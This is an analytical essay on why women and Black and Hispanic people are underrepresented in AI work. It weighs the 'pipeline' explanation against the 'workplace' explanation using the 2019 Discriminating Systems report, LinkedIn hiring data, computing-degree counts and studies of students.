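# Why women and minorities are underrepresented in AI: the pipeline explanation and the workplace explanation

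## The 2019 report and the explanation it attacked

Women and several ethnic minorities hold a small share of jobs in artificial intelligence (AI), especially the best-paid technical ones. In the United States, women made up 26% of new hires into AI roles in 2025, compared with half of new hires in other occupations, according to LinkedIn data in Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026). People disagree about what causes the gap, and therefore about who should act on it.

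According to the pipeline explanation, a group is scarce in a field because too few of its members complete the schooling and make the choices that lead there. Employers can only hire from the labour pool, the people qualified for the job, so if few women study computer science, few will be in the pool. According to the workplace explanation, a group is scarce because of how employers recruit, pay, promote and treat its members. On this view, a company may have plenty of qualified women to choose from but pass them over, or hire them and then drive them out. Driving them out raises attrition, the rate at which people leave a job, an employer or a whole field.

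If the pipeline explanation is right, schools and universities bear most of the responsibility, and scholarships, coding clubs and better teaching are sensible remedies. Companies are responsible if the workplace explanation is right, and coding clubs would then only send girls towards an industry that will treat them badly. Both explanations can be true, and the main difficulty is finding out how much each contributes.

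In *Discriminating Systems*, West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019) argued for the workplace explanation of underrepresentation in AI, largely by attacking the pipeline explanation. The pipeline explanation had a forty-year history and was not originally a theory about women.

### Where the pipeline came from

According to *Stuck in the Pipeline* (Metcalf, 2010), a critical review of research on the scientific workforce, the pipeline model reached the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research, in the 1970s. In the 1980s, when the US government was worried about technological competition from Japan, officials used the model for long-range projections. They considered only the supply of scientists, because spending on education seemed compatible with free-market principles and interfering with employers did not.

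A panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, worked the model out in detail in 1986. In the National Academies' *Flow Diagrams of the Engineering Community*, the panel drew boxes for groups of people ("stocks") and lines for the movement of people between them ("flows"), running from university entrance through training into engineering jobs and out again. It borrowed its arithmetic from the balances that engineers draw up for energy and materials:

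Q₁ + Σfᵢ − Σfₒ = Q₂

Q₁ is the number of people in a stock at the start of a year, Σfᵢ is the number who enter during the year, Σfₒ is the number who leave, and Q₂ is the number at the end. A stock of 1,000 engineers that gains 120 people and loses 90 ends the year at 1,030. The same calculation works for women or any other group counted separately.

The panel was fairly modest about its claims. Its diagrams allowed for movement back into engineering from a "technical reserve" of qualified people outside the field. In the companion chapter, the National Academies' *Modeling*, the panel admitted that its projections generally assumed no change in the key variables, and that it knew "painfully little" about why people choose a course or a job. When it tested its method by projecting the 1950 figures forward thirty years, the actual numbers were between 50% and 100% of the projected ones.

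The panel included women in its model as a way to offset an expected shortage of engineers. It predicted that the number of people turning eighteen each year would fall to about three quarters of its size, and calculated how far the supply of engineers would recover if women doubled their 1984 rate of participation. Metcalf finds the same motive at the NSF, where analysts claimed that white men were hesitating to enrol and looked to "women and minorities" to fill the pipe. *Exploding pipelines*, a paper on engineering education, credits Sue Berryman with applying the pipeline metaphor to the underrepresentation of women and people of colour as a problem in its own right.

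The NSF study "The Science and Engineering Pipeline" gave the model its public name. According to *NSF Review* (Wells, 1992), testimony to Congress from the government's audit office, the agency's policy analysts began the study in 1984 at the White House's request and sent it to more than 2,000 people in April 1987. They projected a cumulative "shortfall" of 692,000 bachelor of science degrees between 1985 and 2010. The NSF used "shortfall" to mean the gap between a historical or expected number and the actual or adjusted one, not the number of jobs that nobody can fill. The NSF told Congress that nine named people had reviewed the study. Wells's office contacted all nine and found that eight had given no formal review, while the ninth could not remember.

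Mervis reported in *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage* that by October 1991 a congressional committee was investigating whether politics had shaped the prediction. At a hearing the following April, expert witnesses told a House subcommittee that the shortage had "never materialized" and that many fields had a surplus of trained workers. They blamed the analysts for using 1984 to 1986, years of peak supply, as a guide to future demand. Peter West (1992) also reported in *Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed* that Peter House, who had done the study, defended it as depicting a hypothetical situation and never meant as a forecast.

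This is stronger evidence against the forecast than against the pipeline explanation, because the forecast was about the total number of graduates and the explanation is about who those graduates are. A country can have far too many engineers and still have few women among them because few women studied engineering.

What the explanation did inherit is the model's picture of a career. People move in one direction through a fixed series of stages, and anyone who fails to appear at the next stage has "leaked". Metcalf gives examples of how odd the bookkeeping becomes. Under the NSF's definitions a degree in computer science counted as science and engineering, but a job as a computer programmer did not. One pair of researchers treated women who moved from mathematics degrees to doctorates in education-related fields, mostly mathematics education, as having left the mathematics and science pipeline.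 Cannady, Greenwald and Harris (2014), in *Problematizing the STEM pipeline metaphor*, checked the picture against a national study that followed American pupils from 1988 and found that the trajectory it implies did not fit. (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.)

The pipeline explanation also inherited a tendency to overlook how employers choose whom to hire. The 1986 panel's equations defined demand as the number of vacancies and had no term for a manager choosing between two applicants.

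### What West, Whittaker and Crawford argued

*Discriminating Systems* was published in April 2019 by the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University. West, Whittaker and Crawford describe it as a year-long pilot study, the first stage of a longer project, and base it on a review of literature from computer science, the social sciences and the humanities. It includes no new dataset, and its statistics come from other sources, often companies' own diversity reports or journalists. Whittaker and Crawford also worked in the industry, at Google and Microsoft Research respectively, and Whittaker had helped organise the 2018 walkout by Google staff over sexual harassment, which they disclose in a note.

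Their main finding on the subject is that "fixing the 'pipeline' won't fix AI's diversity problems." Their argument starts with pipeline studies, which examine why members of a group do not enter or finish training for a field, usually with students as subjects. West and colleagues found that these studies looked almost solely at gender, much less often at race, and even more rarely at both together. Typical questions, they write, include why women avoid computer science, where all the girls have gone, and whether Computer Engineer Barbie might influence young women's career choices. The researchers mostly used surveys, often with small samples or at a single university, and students may answer differently when the researcher teaches at their university.

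West and colleagues then object to where such research tends to put the fault. Studies that question women students about themselves produce explanations about women students, such as a lack of confidence or less programming experience than the men had on arrival. West and colleagues say that these explanations often imply a problem in women's individual psychology, when the problem may be the institution and its culture. The resulting recommendations are addressed to the administrators of university computer science departments, and leave out the companies that hire the graduates and the classmates who behaved badly.

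The pipeline explanation suits companies. In 2016 Facebook's chief diversity officer wrote that proper representation in technology would depend on more people gaining the necessary skills through public education. West and colleagues reply with a comparison from the Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit newsroom, which found that 91 large technology companies with headquarters in Silicon Valley hired higher percentages of Black, Latino and multiracial employees than Facebook that year. *Discriminating Systems* comes closest to testing the pipeline explanation here, because the comparison is between employers with roughly the same local labour pool. The test is rough, however, because the comparison, as West and colleagues report it, covers employees in general, and a company with many sales or support staff recruits from a different pool than one made up mostly of engineers.

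In the last step of their argument, West and colleagues turn to problems that a focus on students overlooks: workplace culture, harassment, exclusionary hiring, unfair pay, "tokenization" and power asymmetries. They say these cause people to leave AI or avoid it altogether. A power asymmetry is an unequal ability to set terms, reward, punish or be heard, as between managers and staff. West and colleagues see it as underlying the other problems. For example, a woman whose harasser also controls her promotion has little to gain by complaining. Tokenization, more often called tokenism, means treating a few members of a group as its representatives or appointing them for show. West and colleagues list it as a cause but give it no section of its own.

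Nearly all of West and colleagues' workplace recommendations are for employers. They want companies to publish pay, including bonuses and share awards, by race and gender across all roles, and to extend pay equity to contract and temporary workers. Companies should also report how many harassment and discrimination claims they receive and what they did about them, and be open about how they set new recruits' grades and salaries. West and colleagues also recommend recruiting beyond elite universities, putting more people from underrepresented groups in senior posts, and tying executive bonuses to hiring and keeping people from those groups. They recommend that universities diversify the departments and conference committees where AI research happens.

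West and colleagues also criticise diversity programmes, the measures (such as training, targets, mentoring and outreach) that institutions use to recruit, keep or promote underrepresented groups. Most of these programmes focus on "women in tech", which West and colleagues think is likely to favour white women over everyone else. A company whose only diversity target is for women can meet it by hiring only white women, and its statistics will look like a success. They call for an intersectional approach, which looks at combinations of traits, such as being both Black and a woman, rather than at each trait alone.

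West and colleagues also claim that exclusion in the workforce and bias in AI products reinforce each other. Their example is an experimental Amazon recruiting tool that learned from the company's past hiring to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". *Bridging the Divide* (2025), a chapter on gender gaps in data science and AI, restates the claim as a feedback loop between male dominance and biased systems.

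### Testing the argument

*Discriminating Systems* relies heavily on the argument that the pipeline must be the wrong place to look because diversity in AI has made no substantial progress after decades of pipeline research. This does not follow, because research on a cause does not remove it. Doctors may study a disease for decades without curing it and still be right about what produces it. To use the lack of progress as evidence against the pipeline explanation, the report would have to show that the supply of women graduates rose and the share of women in the industry did not.

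*Women's Participation in Computing* (2024) cites a count in which women took 22.9% of North American undergraduate degrees in computer science, the same share as in 1977. West and colleagues report that women fell from 37% of US computer science majors in 1984 to 18% in 2015. Women's share of an industry that recruits from such a pool would stagnate even if every employer behaved perfectly. Women's share of the people who list AI engineering skills on LinkedIn did rise, from 23.5% in 2018 to 29.4% in early 2025, according to the World Economic Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2025). West and colleagues distrusted an earlier figure of this kind because people choose which skills to list and the researchers who produced it had guessed gender from first names.

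The workplace explanation can also account for the falling share of women students. West and colleagues say that bad workplaces make people avoid the field as well as leave it, and a student who has heard what the industry is like may pick another subject. Both explanations therefore predict few women in computer science lectures and AI laboratories, so national totals are not evidence for one over the other.

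A better test compares the people employers appoint with the people they could have appointed. *A missed opportunity?* (2026) does this for university professors by simulating what would have happened if universities had filled new chairs according to women's share among lecturers, the formally qualified candidates. The simulated share of women professors exceeded the real one in every year, so a shortage of qualified women could not explain the whole gap. The method cannot tell whether universities preferred men or whether women could not take the posts, for instance because they were less free to move. West and colleagues need a similar result for AI. They claim in a footnote that there are ample qualified candidates, but they cite only two press articles.

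The report's standards of evidence are a second difficulty. West and colleagues fault pipeline studies for small samples and for relying on what students report about themselves. Yet their own evidence of discrimination at the leading technology companies consists largely of a class action against Microsoft, a lawsuit against Tesla, news of a federal investigation at Uber, and a former Facebook employee's account of how the company treated Black staff. These sources are also self-reports, and self-selection distorts them more, because employees decide for themselves whether to complain and contented ones do not sue. A lawsuit can establish that something happened at one company, but not how often such things happen or whether they are more common in computing than in professions where women have done better. West and colleagues need that comparison because they themselves say that diversity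 improved markedly in scientific and technical fields outside computer science and AI.

West and colleagues could not have got much better data from the companies. They describe technology firms fighting reporters and the Department of Labor to keep employment figures secret, which is why they demand that companies publish pay and harassment records. But some evidence does not require a company's cooperation. In a correspondence experiment, for example, researchers send employers matched fictitious applications that differ only in a trait such as the gender or race that the name suggests, and then count the replies. Because the fictitious applicants are equally qualified, the pipeline cannot explain a difference in replies. For hiring, West and colleagues rely instead on Wynn and Correll's observations of recruitment sessions at one West Coast university, where the presenters were overwhelmingly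 men and the women engineers who came rarely spoke.

The two camps may also not be separate. The pipeline research that West and colleagues summarise includes a study by Roli Varma at universities that mainly serve ethnic minorities, where hostility from male classmates and teachers was a prominent reason for leaving computer science in every group except white men. They also cite a US National Academies finding that between 20% and 50% of women students in science and engineering reported harassment. At Carnegie Mellon University, they report, women's enrolment rose dramatically after the university stopped requiring prior programming experience, with no loss in grades or test scores. These are the causes the workplace explanation lists, operating a few years earlier in universities, and none of them puts the fault in women's psychology.

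The trouble seems to be that people use "pipeline" to answer two different questions. One is whether members of a group leave the path to a job before or after employers see them. The other is whether they leave because of their own preferences and preparation or because of how other people treat them. Varma's students left early because of how others treated them, so they can be counted both as evidence for the pipeline explanation, based on when they left, and as evidence of discrimination, based on why. West and colleagues use the word in both senses. They criticize pipeline research for blaming women, but this criticism does not apply to the studies of hostile classrooms that they put under the same heading.

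Suppose, then, that one takes their headline claim to be about timing: more women graduates would not be enough, because employers would lose them. Here the old balance equation is useful, since it has a term for people who leave. A stock stops changing when as many people leave each year as enter. If a fixed fraction d leaves every year, the stock settles at the yearly intake divided by d, so a group that leaves at twice the rate of another ends up half as large for the same intake. West and colleagues cite a figure that almost half the women who go into technology eventually leave, more than double the percentage of men. Taking "double" as a yearly rate, purely for illustration, and assuming that nobody returns, gives these results:

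| Women among new entrants | Women's leaving rate | Women's eventual share of the field |
|---|---|---|
| 22.9% | twice men's | 13% |
| 22.9% | same as men's | 23% |
| 50% | twice men's | 33% |
| 50% | same as men's | 50% |

On these numbers, West and colleagues are right that women would still be well short of half if equal numbers of women and men entered. But women's share would be even lower if the mix of graduates stayed as it is today and women and men left at equal rates. Equalizing leaving rates would raise women's share more than equalizing entry only if women now leave at more than about 3.4 times the rate of men. The table favors the pipeline explanation by treating women's share of degrees as their share of entrants. This assumes that employers hire women in proportion to their share of graduates, which the workplace explanation denies.

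## Workforce and degree statistics

The obvious way to check whether employers hire women in proportion to their share of graduates is to compare that share with women's share of the AI workforce.

### Women in AI jobs

In August 2026, LinkedIn published the most detailed recent count, which showed that women made up 26% of US hires into AI roles in 2025. That average covers very different jobs. According to Axios, women took 18% of new posts as "member of technical staff", a title common in AI laboratories for people who both do research and build software, and about half of new posts as data annotators, who label examples for AI systems to learn from. The median advertised salary was $223,000 for a member of technical staff and $51,000 for an annotator. Burleigh (2026) reports in *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills* that women hold 20% of head of AI posts and 26%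 of director of AI posts.

Without the annotators the 26% would be lower, though how much lower depends on how many of them LinkedIn counted. In HRD's *Women 'remain underrepresented' in AI roles despite jobs boom*, LinkedIn's analysts attribute the gender balance among annotators to employers asking for less specialised education and to the work being hourly, project-based and often remote, which lets people fit it around caring for family. Elsewhere in AI a degree is nearly compulsory. CIO Dive reports that 91% of AI jobs, and more than 95% of the best-paid ones, go to people with at least a bachelor's degree.

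Both explanations could account for this pattern. The pipeline explanation is that women are concentrated in jobs that don't require a computing degree because fewer women than men have one. The workplace explanation is that employers hire women for low-paid jobs but keep them out of high-paid ones.

LinkedIn also compared about 15,000 companies in 27 countries. It defined an "AI company" as one where at least a tenth of all jobs are explicitly AI-related, according to the journalist Josie Cox. Women held 27% of AI roles at these companies and 31% at other firms (Carrier Management, 2026). After adjusting for country, type of role and other factors, LinkedIn's analysts estimated that women's share was about ten percentage points lower in AI jobs than in other jobs, five points lower at AI companies than at other firms, and fifteen points lower among top executives than in more junior posts.

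The best-known number from the study is that women hold 13% of top posts at AI companies. LinkedIn's wording, which CIO Dive quotes, is "C-suite AI leadership roles at AI companies", so the figure doesn't count women who run finance departments. Journalists have described the posts in other ways, including as all executive positions and as "tech-related" ones. Carrier Management puts the comparable share in other sectors at about 19%.

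Women hold 29% of entry-level AI jobs at AI companies and 27% of AI jobs there at all levels. Most of the shortage is therefore already present at entry level, and the steep drop comes near the top, where women hold 13% of executive jobs. The share of women studying computing when today's executives were students does not easily explain that drop, at least for executives who came up through computing. Women's share of US computer science majors halved between 1984 and 2015, so executives now in their fifties and sixties studied alongside proportionally more women than engineers now in their early thirties did.

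Women's share of jobs also falls with seniority outside AI. *Gender Parity in the Intelligent Age* (2025), a World Economic Forum paper written with LinkedIn, reports that women were 24.4% of managers and 12.2% of top executives in STEM in 2024, compared with 39.6% and 24.3% outside STEM.

### How LinkedIn makes its figures

The Forum's paper also gives the fullest account of the rise in women's share of people who list AI engineering skills, from 23.5% to 29.4% across 75 economies. Between 2018 and 2025, the proportion of all women on LinkedIn who listed such a skill rose from 0.1% to 1.1%, and the proportion of men rose from 0.3% to 2.0%. The gender gap widened when measured as the difference between these two proportions, but it narrowed when measured by women's share of the people listing the skills, including in 74 of the 75 economies over the latest five years. Women's share is the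 better guide to the composition of the labour pool.

Women's share of AI jobs has grown more slowly than their share of people listing AI skills. It rose only from 24.9% in 2016 to 26.7% in 2023, according to LinkedIn data that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses on its AI website and explains in a methodological note, *LinkedIn data*. Employers may be slow to hire women who have learned the skills. It is also possible that many of the people newly listing AI skills learned some machine learning for a job in marketing or biology and don't want to become AI engineers. The two series cover different countries and years, so the difference between them is suggestive at best.

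According to the note, LinkedIn builds such numbers from skills that members enter themselves. Its staff sort more than 41,000 standardised skills into 249 groups, one of which is AI engineering. An occupation counts as an AI job if AI skills are common among the people who hold it, whichever industry they work in. The OECD uses only countries where LinkedIn covers at least 40% of the labour force, with an exception for India, and requires a minimum level of information on members' gender.

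*Will AI make the gender gap in the workplace harder to close?* (Duke, 2018) presented LinkedIn's early estimate that women were 22% of the world's AI professionals. LinkedIn identified AI professionals by the skills members chose to list and guessed their gender from their first names. West and colleagues distrusted the estimate because of both practices, and they also doubted that LinkedIn's members represent everyone who works in AI. Guessing gender from first names also leaves out people who are neither men nor women, and it is especially unreliable for names that are not English.

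These objections are fair, but they do not all bias the estimate in the same direction. LinkedIn's later work supports the suspicion that people list their skills unevenly, but the ones who list too few are women. In the Forum's paper, women's share of AI engineering talent rises from 29.8% to 37.7% when LinkedIn adds skills that it infers from the rest of a profile. The paper reports this as a rise of nine points, but the difference between the two figures is about eight. Counts of job titles are less affected by this problem, because a woman who works as a machine learning engineer is counted whether or not she lists machine learning as a skill.

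Random errors in guessing gender would make a small group look bigger than it is. If women are 20% of a workforce and the method misclassifies 5% of each sex, it correctly counts women who make up 19% of the workforce and wrongly adds men who make up another 4%, so its estimate is 23%. In a workforce that is half women, the errors cancel out. If LinkedIn's method still makes errors like this, the true gap between AI hiring and other hiring is somewhat wider than the published one.

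LinkedIn's coverage is harder to judge because it leaves out people who never use the site, and nobody knows what share of the AI workers among them are women.

West and colleagues cited much lower figures than LinkedIn's. Women were 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google, according to the companies' websites. They were also 18% of authors at 21 leading AI conferences, and more than 80% of AI professors were men. These figures date from 2018 and 2019 and are now out of date. They also cover a narrower and more senior group than LinkedIn's, which include anyone with an AI skill or an AI job, so both sets could be accurate. The 2026 figures show a similar gap, with women making up 18% of members of technical staff and 26% of people in AI roles overall.

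### Black and Hispanic staff

Data on race are much poorer. *Discriminating Systems* reports that Black and Latino employees made up 2.5% and 3.6% of staff at Google in 2018, 4% and 5% at Facebook, and 4% and 6% at Microsoft. These percentages cover whole companies, including lawyers and salespeople, so they don't show the racial makeup of AI staff. For the field itself, the report relies on researcher Timnit Gebru's recollection that she was one of six Black people among 8,500 at the main machine learning conference in 2016.

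The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against workplace discrimination, found similar numbers in an older analysis of 75 leading Silicon Valley technology firms. Staff were 3% Black, 6% Hispanic, 41% Asian American and 47% white, according to CIO's *Silicon Valley's tech workforce diversity has long way to go, say feds*. Women made up 30%.

Apple, Facebook and Google published their first diversity reports only in 2014, and some companies have since stopped. West and colleagues recount that one researcher found Google's report covered only 80% of its full-time workforce, which made the shares of women and people of colour look larger. Companies with more than 100 employees also had to file a form with the Commission, called the EEO-1, that broke down their staff by race, gender and broad job type. The form is harder to manipulate because its categories are fixed.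 But the Commission kept the forms confidential, as journalists at Reveal, the publication of the Center for Investigative Reporting, explained in an article that SFMOMA reprinted. Reveal sued the Department of Labor for the forms of firms with government contracts and won their release, as it describes in Truthdig's *The Embarrassing Secret Behind These Tech Giants' Diversity Figures*.

Data on the AI and data science workforce had not improved much by 2025, when *Bridging the Divide* described them as fragmented and seldom broken down by race. The best recent substitute is data on academics in computing. In 2025, 2.2% of them were Black, 2.8% Hispanic, 31% Asian and 48.4% white, according to the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments.

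### Who graduates

The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* is the standard count of computing degrees. It covers departments in the United States and Canada that award doctorates, so it leaves out many smaller colleges.

Women earned 25.1% of the computer science bachelor's degrees that the surveyed departments awarded in 2024–25, according to the Computing Research Association's *Bachelor's Programs*. The national figure for 2023 was 23%, according to the National Girls Collaborative Project's *STEM Statistics*, although women earn about 57% of all American bachelor's degrees. Women were 24.4% of students enrolled for a computer science bachelor's degree, 24.0% of new doctoral students and 23.6% of people who received a doctorate, according to the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*. Since women's share barely changes between these stages, whatever keeps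 them out of computer science in North America mostly acts before they enrol.

The pattern is different for Black and Hispanic students. Half of all computer science doctorates go to people who are not US residents, so the fairest way to follow a group is to exclude them and anyone whose race the department did not know. The shares below are calculated this way from the association's counts.

| Stage, 2025 survey | Black | Hispanic |
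|---|---|---|
| Enrolled for a computer science bachelor's degree | 8.6% | 16.5% |
| Received a computer science bachelor's degree | 5.2% | 11.8% |
| Applied for a doctorate in computing | 5.2% | 7.2% |
| Received an offer of a doctoral place in computing | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| Began a computer science doctorate | 5.7% | 7.1% |
| Received a computer science doctorate | 2.6% | 4.8% |

The rows describe different people in the same year, so a drop in a group's share from one row to the next does not by itself show that its members are leaving. A student who received a doctorate in 2025 probably began it around 2019. Black students' share will be higher among beginners than among finishers if they drop out more often, but also if departments have been admitting more Black students lately and everybody finishes. Only a study that follows individuals can tell these explanations apart. The rows for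 applications and offers do cover the same round of admissions. In that round, Black applicants' share of offers was slightly higher than their share of applications, and Hispanic applicants' share of offers was slightly lower.

Few Black or Hispanic US residents earn doctorates in computer science. The departments that replied awarded 1,909 of these doctorates, including 14 to Black US residents, three of them women, and 26 to Hispanic US residents, two of them women. The true numbers are probably a little higher, because the departments did not know the race or residency of 410 recipients. Still, a laboratory that recruited only people with new American doctorates could not employ many Black women, however fairly it hired. The shares were also low in 2019, when Black graduates made up 2.4% and Hispanic graduates 3.2% of US residents who earned AI doctorates, according to *The AI Index 2021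 Report* (Zhang, Mishra, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2021).

The pool is larger at lower levels and outside the research universities. In 2023 American universities awarded more than twice as many computing degrees to Black, Latina and Native American women as in 2017, according to the National Girls Collaborative Project. In 2024–25 Black students earned 10.2% of all US bachelor's degrees and 7.5% of those in STEM, according to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Black Students Earned Less than Five Percent of Physics Bachelor's Degrees Awarded*. Their 5.2% share of computer science degrees in the survey is about half their share of all bachelor's degrees.

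### Comparing jobs with degrees

Women made up 26% of AI hires and earned about 25% of computer science degrees. At first sight, this supports the pipeline explanation, since employers seem to hire women almost exactly in proportion to their share of degrees.

That conclusion depends on what counts as the supply. Women's chance of being hired, as a fraction of men's, is the ratio of women to men among those hired divided by the ratio of women to men in the pool. For members of technical staff, with a pool that is a quarter women, it is (18 ÷ 82) ÷ (25 ÷ 75), or about 0.65. The table shows this fraction for three possible pools, rounded to the nearest 5%.

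| Assumed pool | Women in pool | Women's hiring rate as a share of men's, all AI roles | Same, members of technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI doctorates | 18% | 160% | 100% |
| People with computer science bachelor's degrees | 25% | 105% | 65% |
| People with any STEM degree | 35.5% | 65% | 40% |

Zhang and colleagues report that women earned, on average, at most 18% of AI doctorates in North America over the 2010s. The 35.5% is women's share of STEM graduates in 2017 in LinkedIn's international data, so it is only a rough guide to the American supply. The first row implies that employers treat women and men alike when they recruit members of technical staff, while the last implies that a woman is two fifths as likely as a man to be hired.

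People who dispute whether there are enough qualified women often disagree about which degrees to count. A company that requires a doctorate in machine learning can truthfully report that it hires women in proportion to their share of those doctorates, and its critics can reply that the requirement is itself the barrier, because good engineers with other degrees could do the work. Bachelor's graduates seem the most defensible pool for a job that is half software engineering, but recruits also include people who graduated ten years ago, when women earned a smaller share of the degrees. Comparing hires with degrees also cannot distinguish women the company rejected from women who never applied.

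The Forum's paper makes a similar comparison for STEM as a whole. Women were 35.5% of STEM graduates in 2017 but 29.6% of people starting STEM jobs in 2018, which implies that women moved into these jobs at roughly three quarters of the men's rate. A summary on the Forum's website, *Can AI fix the gender gap in STEM?* (2025), misstates this as only 29.6% of the women still being in STEM roles a year later, which would be a much larger loss.

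Even the correct version of the statistic has more than one possible explanation. Women earn most American degrees in biology and about a quarter of those in engineering. If biology graduates are less likely than engineering graduates to get jobs that LinkedIn classes as STEM, women with STEM degrees would be less likely on average than men to get such jobs, even if employers treated women and men with degrees in the same subject identically.

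### Employers who share a labour pool

Comparing employers that recruit from the same pool avoids the argument over which pool is right. Two neighbouring software companies in Silicon Valley, for example, should have much the same pool.

Reveal reported figures in 2018 for 177 large technology companies based in Silicon Valley. It worked with two scholars at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Donald Tomaskovic-Devey and JooHee Han, who had access to the confidential EEO-1 forms and published their own analysis as UMass Amherst's *Is Silicon Valley Tech Diversity Possible Now?*. They argued in The Conversation's *Searching for diversity in Silicon Valley tech firms* (2018) that all 177 firms develop innovative products and hire in competitive labour markets, and that some manage to employ a diverse staff, which raises the question of why the others do not.

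If the pipeline alone explained underrepresentation, firms' workforces would differ from the hiring pool, and from each other, only by chance. For example, if a quarter of the pool are women and each firm hires 400 people from it at random, about 95% of firms will end up with between 21% and 29% women. A much wider spread means that something about the firms matters, such as where they advertise, whom they interview, how they treat staff or their reputation among women.

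The same reasoning weakens some of the headline findings. According to The Week's *Silicon Valley is even whiter than you think*, three of the 177 companies had no Black employees, ten had no Black women, and the median share of Black executives was zero. If 3% of the people qualified to be executives are Black, which is the proportion the Commission found among staff in its 75 firms, a company with 20 executives chosen at random would have no Black executive 54% of the time. Chance alone would then produce a median of zero.

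The absence of Black staff across a whole company is stronger evidence, but only if the company is large. With the same 3%, it would happen by chance at about one in 21 firms with 100 employees and about one in 440 firms with 200. This doesn't explain the 3% or make it acceptable, but the absence of Black staff in a small group is weak evidence about the employer.

In the comparison West and colleagues cite, 91 of the 177 companies did better than Facebook, which puts it almost exactly in the middle. The local supply doesn't excuse Facebook's record, since about half its neighbours did better with the same supply, but Facebook was not unusually bad by this comparison.

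The most serious objection to the firm comparisons seems to be that, in a fixed pool, a firm that hires more women leaves fewer for the others. If two companies hire everyone in a pool of 50 women and 150 men, 100 people each, and the friendlier company hires 35 women, the other can hire only 15. The difference is large and entirely due to the employers, yet the combined workforce is 25% women and would remain so even if the worse company copied the better one perfectly. Variation between firms therefore refutes the claim that employers make no difference, but it does not measure how much the whole industry would change if all of them improved. That depends on whether better employers would keep or attract women who now leave computing or never join it.

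LinkedIn's data from 27 countries allow a similar comparison within AI. Women hold 27% of AI roles at AI companies and 31% at other firms. A shortage of women with AI skills does not easily explain this difference, because both groups of employers recruit people for AI work. After adjusting for country and role, a gap of about five points remains in women's share of the whole workforce. But an AI laboratory may want research experience that a bank does not, in which case the two would be recruiting from different groups of candidates.

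### Why a head count cannot settle it

A hypothetical example shows how supply, hiring and retention combine. In a pool of 1,000 qualified people, 250 are women. Employers hire 16% of the women and 20% of the men, or 40 women and 150 men. After some years, 60% of the women and 80% of the men hired remain, or 24 women and 120 men. Women are then 16.7% of the staff, compared with 25% of the pool.

Each step multiplies the one before it:

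women ÷ men on the staff = (women ÷ men in the pool) × (women's hiring rate ÷ men's) × (women's staying rate ÷ men's)

With the numbers above, the ratio of women to men is ⅓ × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.2, or one woman for every five men. The pipeline explanation is about the first factor, and the workplace explanation is about the other two. Changing the factors separately and together gives four cases.

| Women in the pool | Hiring and staying rates | Women on the staff |
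|---|---|---|
| 25% | unequal, as above | 16.7% |
| 25% | equal for women and men | 25% |
| 40% | unequal, as above | 28.6% |
| 40% | equal for women and men | 40% |

Equal treatment alone adds 8.3 points to women's share, and a better supply alone adds 11.9. Doing both adds 23.3, more than the sum of the two, because better schooling achieves more when employers treat its graduates fairly, and fair employers achieve more when there are more women to hire. No single number of percentage points can therefore measure the pipeline's part of a shortage, since the amount depends on which factor is fixed first. Logarithms avoid this problem by turning the multiplied factors into a sum. In this example, about two thirds of the distance from equal numbers comes from the pool and one third from hiring and retention. This method works only when all three factors are known.

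A head count shows only the combined effect of who is in the hiring pool, who gets hired and who stays. Women would make up 16.7% of staff if they were 16.7% of the pool and employers treated everyone alike, but also if they were 40% of the pool and their combined chance of being hired and staying was 30% of men's. Knowing the makeup of the pool still wouldn't show whether the gap came from hiring or retention. If women were a quarter of the pool, they would be 16.7% of staff at a company that hired them at 60% of the men's rate and kept everyone, and also at one that hired fairly and then lost two in five women but no men. The first company would need to change its recruiting, while the second would need to find out why women leave.

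## Studies of students and career choice

Most of the shortage of women in North American computing already exists when students enrol for a first degree, so researchers who want to explain it have to study young people and what puts them off. West and colleagues complain that researchers who do this tend to blame the women. Some do, but in several of the best-known studies the researchers blame the university, and one team followed students into the companies where they interned.

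### Good grades and falling confidence

In autumn 1995, 95 undergraduates entered Carnegie Mellon University's computer science programme, one of the strongest in the United States, and seven of them were women. Women were also leaving the programme at about twice the rate of men, and the Sloan Foundation funded a study of the causes. Allan Fisher, the computer science school's associate dean for undergraduates, and Jane Margolis, a specialist in gender and education, ran the study and reported it in *Unlocking the Clubhouse* (2002). They conducted more than 230 interviews with 51 women and 48 men on the course, following individual students for up to four years.

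Fisher and Margolis interviewed women repeatedly from the start of the process, and often saw a woman lose confidence first and interest afterwards. A single exit interview would have missed this, because women who switched to another subject said that they were "just not interested". Low marks usually did not cause the loss of confidence. The women compared themselves with the popular picture of a computer scientist, someone obsessed with the machine, and thought they fell short.

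Women arrived with much less hands-on experience of computing than most men. But experience on arrival did not predict who succeeded in the programme, so women who panicked because male classmates had been programming for years were wrong to think this meant they would do worse. Some women also had to listen to remarks like "You are only here because you are a girl." West and colleagues cite a study that found a similar mistake outside Carnegie Mellon, where students of both sexes wrongly believed that men taking computer science had better grades.

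The design has weaknesses. Fisher ran the programme that the students were describing, the kind of arrangement West and colleagues worry about. The university accepted one applicant in six, so most of its students had been the best in their schools, and the shock of being average may be worse there than elsewhere. Fisher and Margolis also had no comparison group of women in another field, such as biology. If women in biology lose confidence just as often but stay, then lost confidence alone can't explain why women leave computing.

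Varma (2007) looked beyond elite universities and interviewed 150 computer science and computer engineering students at seven campuses that award a high proportion of their degrees to underrepresented minorities. The sample had 15 women and 15 men from each of five groups: white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and American Indian. According to West and colleagues, half of the students believed computing had a "geek" culture, and women were much more likely than men to say the image did not fit them. Varma's finding that hostility from classmates and teachers helped drive students out is harder to interpret, because the interviewees were still enrolled, in their second or third year, and were explaining why others had left or why they had considered leaving themselves. The groups are also small, so if 7 of 15 Black women mentioned hostility, for example, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere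 from about 20% to 70%.

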